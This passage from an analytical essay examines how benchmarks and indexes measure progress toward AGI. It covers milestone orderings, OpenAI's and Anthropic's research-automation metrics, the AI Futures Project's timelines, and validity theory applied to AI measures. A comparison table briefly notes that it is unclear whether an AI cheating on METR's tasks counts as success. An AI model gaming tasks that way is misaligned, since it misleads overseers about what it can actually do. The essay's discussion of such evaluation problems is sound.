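Only the last pair of pass marks breaks the order, so a benchmark maker should set the marks before seeing the scores. The reversal is still a warning, because it happened within a single subject. Vaintrob quotes Greg Burnham, who has written about the benchmark, as suggesting that many of its problems need advanced techniques but only fairly straightforward uses of them. Such problems seem impossible to people who don't know the techniques but may be easy for a model that has read about them. There is even less reason to expect models to reach milestones as different as conversation and invention in the order that people would find natural.

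A larger problem is that the test can't check the order of milestones that no system has passed. If the only patterns so far are 1000 and 1100, no system has passed the last two milestones, and we could swap them without contradicting any result. Most of a path to AGI consists of such milestones, so past results can support only its beginning. Even the early milestones may have been passed in a certain order because developers worked on them in that order.

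A Guttman scale also gives only an order, so a system that passes three of four milestones isn't necessarily 75 percent of the way to AGI. Michell's imaginary test without random errors would also give only an order.

### Tracking the automation of AI research

Companies now follow the route through automated AI research most closely. In September 2026, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

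Whether OpenAI had reached the milestone depends heavily on the words "under human direction". The company estimated that in October its agents completed only 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. That is compatible with reaching the milestone, because an intern who needs help can still be useful. But reaching the milestone does not mean that AI can do several days' work alone.

OpenAI also defined the milestone, did the measuring and announced the result. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) argues that whoever defines AGI also determines when people can say it has arrived. He says a definition is less suitable as a public standard if its author profits from a particular verdict, though that doesn't make the definition false. The same problem applies to smaller milestones, and an outside group could reduce it by checking a sample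 of the tasks.

Anthropic uses an index instead of a single milestone. In September 2026 it said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work as of August, up from less than 1 percent in February, though people still supervise that work. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings behind the index. Models can rate far more work than people could, but if they overestimate Claude's contribution, the index will be too high. A constant bias would distort the trend less, although the trend could still be wrong if the raters also changed.

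Even with perfect ratings, the share depends on how one counts work. Suppose Claude leads 26 of 100 tasks, and those 26 take an hour each while the other 74 take ten hours each. Claude leads 26 percent of the tasks but only about 3 percent of the working time. The share can also rise without Claude taking over any work that people used to do. If Claude leads 10 of 100 tasks, and the company then gives it 20 minor tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, its share of tasks rises from 10 to 25 percent.

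Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also describes reproducing existing research as a prerequisite for original research. CORE-Bench tests reproduction by giving a model the code and data behind a published paper and asking it to rerun the code and confirm the results. AI systems went from succeeding about 20 percent of the time in 2024 to saturating the test fifteen months later. The prerequisite is plausible for research that consists of running experiments on a computer, but less so for mathematics, where a model can prove a new theorem without rerunning anyone's code.

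### One year or three?

The AI Futures Project has done the most to connect stages to measurements. Its main milestone, the Automated Coder, is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A later milestone is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. No benchmark tests directly for an Automated Coder, so the forecasters first used METR's 80 percent time horizon and estimated how long it would have to be for an AI to qualify.

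Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, originally put the requirement at three years of human work. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that he cut it to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. It lists this as one of four main reasons his median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Another was that he now expected horizons to double every four months.

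To see how much the requirement matters, suppose the 80 percent horizon starts at about four hours, as it did for Claude Mythos Preview, and doubles every four months. A working year is about 2,000 hours.

| Required 80 percent horizon | Doublings needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 5.4 | 1.8 years |
| One year | 9.0 | 3.0 years |
| Three years | 10.6 | 3.5 years |

At this constant rate, Kokotajlo's cut brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of his total change. His actual model allows for faster growth, which would make the effect smaller. The one-month requirement comes from Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), which suggests AI research might start to speed up substantially at that point. This is an earlier stage than full automation of coding, so the two requirements don't contradict each other. But someone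 who confused them would be wrong by more than a year, even with perfect measurements of the horizon.

In August, the forecasters acknowledged that they didn't know what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now rely most on coding uplift, meaning how much faster AI makes a company's engineers. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes engineers twice as fast, and that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months. He expects an Automated Coder to make them 20 times as fast.

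The extra speed would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Uncertainty about the end point has little effect on this estimate, because raising the requirement to 32 times adds only three or four months. But the current speed-up is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treats a METR study's figure of 1.04 times as something like a lower bound, and mentions that a survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4 times. With everything else unchanged, the wait is about 44 months using METR's figure and 13 months using the survey average.

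The forecasters' third method uses the revenue of the leading AI company. They were surprised that all three methods gave similar dates, and took this as a somewhat encouraging sign. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had worked on each method, but the same forecasters chose the requirements for all three, and they say they may have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views.

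### A wrong path

Several routes to AGI may exist, and a benchmark that follows the wrong one could mislead people more than a benchmark with no stated path. Readers may be reassured that AI has barely started on the benchmark's first stage while developers are making rapid progress on another route. Fletcher and Khan also argue that the path could differ depending on whether AI has to match people or exceed them, and whether it has to do so at all tasks or only some.

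AI may also become extremely powerful without reaching the AI Futures Project's milestones. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model with 8 parameters instead of 33. Its author suspects that existing trends would still produce extremely powerful AI within a moderate time, even if AI never fully automated coding or developed superhuman research taste. If so, people who rely on the arrival of an Automated Coder as a warning might never get that warning.

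Eli Lifland, another of the AI Futures forecasters, argues for being specific anyway in AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview about the group's scenario *AI 2027*. He says vague statements are more likely to be true, but working things out in detail produces specific hypotheses, which can be valuable even if each is unlikely. The group has since checked the scenario against events, and by August 2026 it judged that AI progress was going about 70 to 90 percent as fast as predicted. It also found incorrect predictions, such as China's government consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened.

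So people can discover that a stated path is wrong, but they can't check one that an index leaves unstated. This reply is convincing if the makers publish their milestones and pass marks in advance and keep reporting the misses. It is much weaker if they publish only a percentage of the distance covered, because readers can't tell from that whether a system has taken a different path.

Benchmark makers could also draw a map with branches instead of a single line. Suppose the four research milestones require only that reproducing results comes first and running whole projects comes last, with the other two in either order. System R then fits the map, as do P and Q. However, the map can't rank Q against R, and it allows 6 of the 16 patterns instead of 5. If either of the middle milestones were enough to reach the last one, the map would allow 8. Each added route makes the map less likely to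 be wrong but leaves fewer results that could disprove it.

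## What would justify committing to one dimension?

A benchmark maker who draws a path, fits an index or counts hours of work asks readers to accept a conclusion that goes well beyond the test results. Psychologists have long argued about what justifies such a conclusion. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea of construct validity in 1955, and Samuel Messick later argued that the consequences of using a test also bear on its validity.

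*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) explains Michael Kane's view that validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of a test's scores, rather than to the test itself. Whoever proposes a use should first set out the argument that leads from the score to the conclusion, and then give evidence for each step, with more evidence for broader conclusions.

Suppose a system solves 60 of 100 office tasks, and a newspaper concludes that AI can do most office work. The conclusion follows only if the tasks resemble office work in general, their mix matches the mix in real offices, and "solved" means good enough for an employer. If any of these conditions fails, the argument fails, even if the count of 60 is accurate.

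### From a word to a number

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) applies this tradition to AI by separating four levels. The background concept is everything people mean by a word. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, including what counts as evidence and how to combine it. The measurement instrument consists of the tasks, grading instructions and software that produce scores, and the measurements are the scores.

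The AGI Score of Hendrycks and colleagues fits this scheme well. Its background concept is AGI in all its meanings, and its systematized concept is a well-educated adult's proficiency in ten equally weighted abilities. The instrument is the set of tasks and how graders judge them, and GPT-5's 57 percent is one measurement. Someone who thinks speed has nothing to do with intelligence objects to the definition, while someone who thinks drawing circles with a mouse is a poor test of speed objects to the instrument. Employers, teachers and the public can debate the definition without knowing anything about software, which Wallach and colleagues see as a major advantage of separating the levels.

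In this scheme, the weights are part of the definition. If a benchmark maker sets them only in the code that averages the scores, other people never get a chance to object at the stage when they could have understood the choice. Wallach and colleagues find that AI researchers often skip the definition and go straight from the word to the instrument. For example, MATH and FrontierMath both count as tests of mathematical reasoning, but MATH's description refers to problem solving, while FrontierMath's refers to possible contributions to mathematical research.

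*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives an example of the harm a poor definition can do. Some American health programmes offer extra help to patients with complex needs, and used software to choose those who would benefit most. The software predicted each patient's future costs, on the assumption that people who need more care cost more. But patients with less access to care also cost less, however ill they are. Only 18 percent of the patients selected by one such model were Black, although Black Americans have worse health on average. More accurate predictions would not have fixed this, because the software was predicting cost rather than need for care.

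### Eight requirements

Validity theory suggests eight requirements for a claim based on a single dimension, though it doesn't supply a checklist for AI indexes. A measure can fail any of the eight.

The makers should state what their measure is for. Branford and Kraft mention four common uses: finding a model's errors during development, choosing a model to buy, deciding whether a system is ready for release, and learning what models can do. To check that a stated use is specific enough, a critic can propose very different weights and ask whether they would suit that use less well. "Measuring overall intelligence" fails this check because it gives no way to tell whether other weights would be worse. Evidence for one use also doesn't automatically support another, so a measure that helps buyers needs to be checked again before a regulator relies on it.

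The definition has to exclude something. A critic should be able to describe a system that meets it but not the closest rival definition. Aguilera Briones examines the claim that current models are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. If AGI means outperforming that adult on many tasks, the claim could be true. If it means matching that adult across the full range of abilities, the models he considered fail, largely because they can't store long-term memories. Both definitions compare models to the same adult, so specifying that comparison doesn't make the claim precise. People needn't all agree on a definition, though. Jacobs and Wallach think that for contested ideas, it is enough to state which understanding one is measuring.

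Next, the makers need a rule for sampling tasks, which must specify the larger set the tasks come from. A second team can test the rule by using it to collect a new set. If a system solves 60 of 100 tasks in the first set but only 35 of 100 in the second, the rule is too loose, because luck alone would rarely move the score by more than about 14 points. Jacobs and Wallach describe an unstable measure from American schools, a formula that rated teachers by changes in their students' test scores. One experienced teacher got 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

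The weights and the combining rule need reasons that evidence could overturn. If an index weights each kind of work by the hours people spend on it, labour statistics can show that a weight is wrong. Evidence can also count against adding the scores. Suppose one system scores 60 on both planning and memory, while another scores 100 on planning and 20 on memory, so their totals are equal. If the index is supposed to show which systems can run a month-long project, and the first system succeeds at this far more often, a plain sum is the wrong rule.

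Even good reasons rarely determine a weight exactly, so a conclusion should hold across the whole range of reasonable weights. In the first section's example, system B leads system A by 40 − 70*w* points, where *w* is the weight on mathematics. The lead changes linearly with *w*, so we only need to check the ends of the range. If the reasonable range is 0.3 to 0.5, B's lead is between 5 and 19 points, and B ranks higher throughout. If the range is 0.5 to 0.7, B goes from 5 points ahead to 9 points behind, so the two systems can't be ranked. The benchmark's makers should publish the range before they see any scores, so that they can't choose one that gives the answer they want.

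The unit has to suit the claim. If a claim depends on equal intervals, critics can test it by redrawing the scale with another curve that fits the scores about as well.

The measure should also predict something outside the test. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish this from the usual check in computer science, whether a model predicts new data of the same kind. Predicting scores on another benchmark is closer to the usual check. Predicting how much of a system's work employers accept without changes would be a stronger test.

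A useful prediction must also be more accurate than simpler ones. Kearns, for example, built a statistical model that separates ability from model size, and it predicted scores on unseen benchmarks more accurately than an existing method that doesn't separate them. Tests of different things can also correlate too closely. According to *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022), measures of social intelligence correlate highly with measures of mental alertness, which makes it hard to show that the two measure different things. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) checks 56 AI benchmarks for such problems.

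Checks like these need a threshold for failure. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) points out that the traditional comparison of correlations has no principled threshold, and proposes a formal test instead. Zhu set a threshold in advance, requiring that removing the effect of release date lower the main factor's share by at least 15 percentage points. The share fell by 14.9 points, and Zhu reported a failure.

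Finally, the makers should publish a rule for revising the measure before they need it. Tests become too easy as models improve, and they can break for other reasons. Branford and Kraft mention a popular benchmark for offensive language that depends on an outside scoring service that is about to close. Aguilera Briones thinks changes should apply only to future results and old results should remain interpretable. Outsiders can check this by scoring older systems on the new version. That would be easier if makers released results for each question, as *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes.

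### Scoring the definitions of AGI

Aguilera Briones has his own criteria for a narrower purpose, to judge whether a definition of AGI could settle a public dispute about whether AGI has arrived. He asks whether people could turn the definition into a test, and whether it requires breadth, is clear about autonomy, specifies a standard of comparison, and keeps the same meaning over time.

| Definition | Testable | Broad | Clear on autonomy | Clear standard | Stable |
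|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at many tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficient learning of new skills (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

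The last two definitions get identical marks, although knowledge of history would count as progress under one and not the other. That makes sense for his purpose, because two definitions can be equally good at settling disputes and still give different answers. But someone choosing a dimension also has to justify the weights and the unit, and show that the score predicts something. His criteria mostly leave out these requirements. He acknowledges that a high mark for testability doesn't show that a test designed for people measures the same thing in AI.

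Some of the marks also look generous. The ten-ability definition gets high marks for testability and its standard of comparison, even though graders can disagree about the total and a typical graduate might fall well short of 100 percent. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and marked them himself, and he says nobody has yet checked whether other people would give the same marks. His evidence on Chollet's definition stops at ARC-AGI-2, so it doesn't cover the games in ARC-AGI-3.

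He also adds an audit of who controls the definition, which the eight requirements don't cover. It records who wrote the definition, who benefits from a particular verdict, who decides whether a system has passed, whether anyone can appeal, and who may change the rules. A published revision rule, for example, is much less reassuring if the company being tested can rewrite it. He reports the audit's findings without scoring them.

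He also argues that a definition's strictness should depend on its purpose. False alarms are acceptable in a definition used to trigger safety measures early, but not in one used to settle a legal dispute.

### Four measures compared

The marks below are judgements about whether the public evidence supports a typical claim that people base on each measure.

| | Epoch Capabilities Index | METR's time horizon | AGI Score | ARC-AGI-3 |
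|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | AI has improved faster since 2024 | The software tasks AI can do keep doubling in length | GPT-5 is over halfway to AGI | GPT-6 Astra learns new games as efficiently as people |
| Stated use | Partly met: follows trends, but for no particular decision | Met: estimates how much work AI can do alone | Partly met: measures distance to a stated end, but for no particular decision | Met: compares AI's learning with people's |
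| Definition | Unmet: capability is whatever number best fits the scores | Partly met: unclear whether cheating counts as success | Met: ten abilities and a human standard | Partly met: unclear whether memory software is part of the system |
| Sampling rule | Partly met: criteria for tests, but no defined set of tasks to sample | Partly met: wide range of lengths, but few messy tasks | Partly met: lists kinds of task, but graders choose the questions | Partly met: secret, varied games, but all small and closed-ended |
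| Weights and combining rule | Partly met: statistical reasons that don't show importance | Partly met: one curve for tasks that may not fit it | Partly met: equal weights favour breadth, but planning counts no more than moving a mouse | Partly met: reasons for the formula, but others would also be reasonable |
| Survives other weights | Partly met: faster growth on three of four measures, which may share a bias | Met: growth at both 50 and 80 percent success | Unmet: below half if weaknesses count more | Met: Astra's best score is close to perfect |
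| Suitable unit | Unmet: the assumed curve sets the intervals | Met: minutes suit a claim about task length | Unmet: points for different abilities may not be equal amounts | Partly met: counts actions, but not cost or earlier training |
| Outside prediction | Partly met: tracks time horizons, which are also test results | Partly met: real research tasks show growth too, but productivity gains are much smaller | Unmet: no established link to performance outside the tests | Unmet: no established link to learning outside games |
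| Revision rule | Partly met: published criteria, but no rule for balancing them | Partly met: documented versions, but models outgrow the tasks | Partly met: fixed abilities, but the tests can change | Partly met: numbered versions, but scores aren't comparable between them |

ARC-AGI-3 is rated "met" for holding up under other weights because Astra's score would stay above 90 percent however the games were weighted. Astra averaged 99.9 percent over 55 games with OpenAI's own memory features, and no game can score above 100, so its lowest score on any game must be above 90 percent. The choice of harness affects this score much more than the weights do.

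Adding up the marks would be a mistake, because a total would treat all eight requirements as equally important and let strengths make up for weaknesses. For example, the claim that AI has improved faster since 2024 depends on equal intervals. If the intervals are arbitrary, the claim is unsupported, however strong the evidence for the other requirements.

The time horizon does best, mainly because its claim is narrow. If the claim covered "any work" instead of "software tasks", its sampling rule would fail, since METR's tasks are nearly all in software and related fields. Epoch's index would do better if it claimed less, for example only that it predicts how models will do on new tests resembling the old ones. That claim has a clear definition and doesn't require equal intervals. Both examples follow Kane's rule that broader conclusions need more evidence.

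The biggest gap is in outside prediction, where no measure is rated "met". The time horizon comes closest because OpenAI has recorded how often its agents complete real research tasks. A first step for the AGI Score would be to check whether two models with the same total but different profiles do equally well at the same job. If they don't, the total leaves out something that matters for that job.

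### The case against committing

Some people who accept all these requirements may still think it unwise to commit to one dimension, partly because every company would then optimise for the same target. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the company's results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit" and that it used different models for different benchmarks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a European Commission review that lists misaligned incentives and the risk of gaming among nine systemic problems with AI benchmarks.

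Companies already optimise for indexes that don't justify their weights, though, and an explicit choice at least shows which abilities they have a reason to neglect. Checking whether scores predict outcomes outside the benchmark also gives some protection. If scores rise by 20 points but employers accept no more of the systems' work, there is good reason to suspect gaming. This doesn't answer Branford and Kraft's larger complaint that famous benchmarks concentrate prestige in rich labs and narrow everyone else's research. Messick would count those effects as evidence about validity too. A well-justified measure could even make the problem worse, because more people would trust it.

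Critics can also say that choosing a dimension settles a dispute about values by decree. Jacobs and Wallach similarly worry that people often debate values in mathematical terms that those affected can't easily follow. A set of weights could create this problem. But any score has weights, and people can challenge them more easily if a benchmark's makers publish them with reasons in plain language.

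Publishing the reasons for a measure doesn't give everyone a say, however. Aguilera Briones notes that the 19 countries in a Latin American AI index receive about 1.12 percent of global investment in AI, although they produce about 6.6 percent of the world's economic output. Governments there mostly adopt definitions written elsewhere. He thinks they need enough expertise to dispute a definition, certify systems by criteria they can defend, and refuse a revision, though he doesn't want each government to invent its own definition. Without institutions that can do this, publishing the reasons would mainly help people who already have influence.

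Another objection is that committing to any one dimension is premature without a theory of intelligence. Jacobs and Wallach offer a partial answer by distinguishing measurements that represent a physical property, such as height, from pragmatic ones designed for a purpose. Social scientists measure socioeconomic status by combining income, education, occupation and other facts. They use different combinations for different studies, and don't need a law of nature to set the weights. An AI index can be useful in the same way, but it supports only the claims for which its makers have evidence. The objection therefore still applies to claims about the speed of progress in general intelligence, though not to an index that helps a company choose between two models.

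Dhar and colleagues want to measure generality instead of intelligence. They think intelligence tests often rest on three assumptions: that we want systems that can do many things, that there is a fixed set of tasks worth testing, and that intelligence is a real property that explains success. They keep only the first. In their thought experiment, three engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The engineer who trains a robot for all three sports succeeds. The one who decides that only handball and badminton matter gets a robot that can't play polo, and the one who looks for a general "athletic intelligence" finds that the sports make incompatible demands.

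They are right that we can measure breadth without assuming that a single hidden quantity explains it. But in the example of the successful engineer, polo was on the list of sports from the start, so someone had already decided which sports counted. Their mathematical result requires a similar choice. Learning from *n* tasks improves the guarantee about performance on related tasks by a factor of about √*n*, but the guarantee covers only tasks drawn from the same distribution, and someone has to choose that distribution.

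Where possible, Lewis would prefer to replace talk of overall capability with specific questions. For example, someone who wants to know whether AI is a major cybersecurity risk can look at incidents, insurance premiums, reported software flaws, test results and testimonials. He accepts that each of these is murky, and that how much weight each should get depends on how the question is worded.

This objection is strong because a specific question gives the measurement a stated use, which a broad index often lacks. Someone still has to weigh a rise in incidents against a fall in premiums, but the question gives people a basis for arguing about the weights. A specific question seems less helpful when a contract or law refers to AGI itself, because someone then has to decide what counts as AGI.

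Even then, the parties may be able to remove the reference. Aguilera Briones traces how Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement. From 2019, according to public accounts, OpenAI could decide whether it had reached AGI. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any such declaration. In April 2026 they changed the terms again, and the remaining payments no longer depended on technological milestones. This shows that two companies with a lot of money at stake could set payment terms without first agreeing on whether AGI had arrived. It doesn't prove that the old trigger was unworkable, because the companies didn't publish their reasons for the change.
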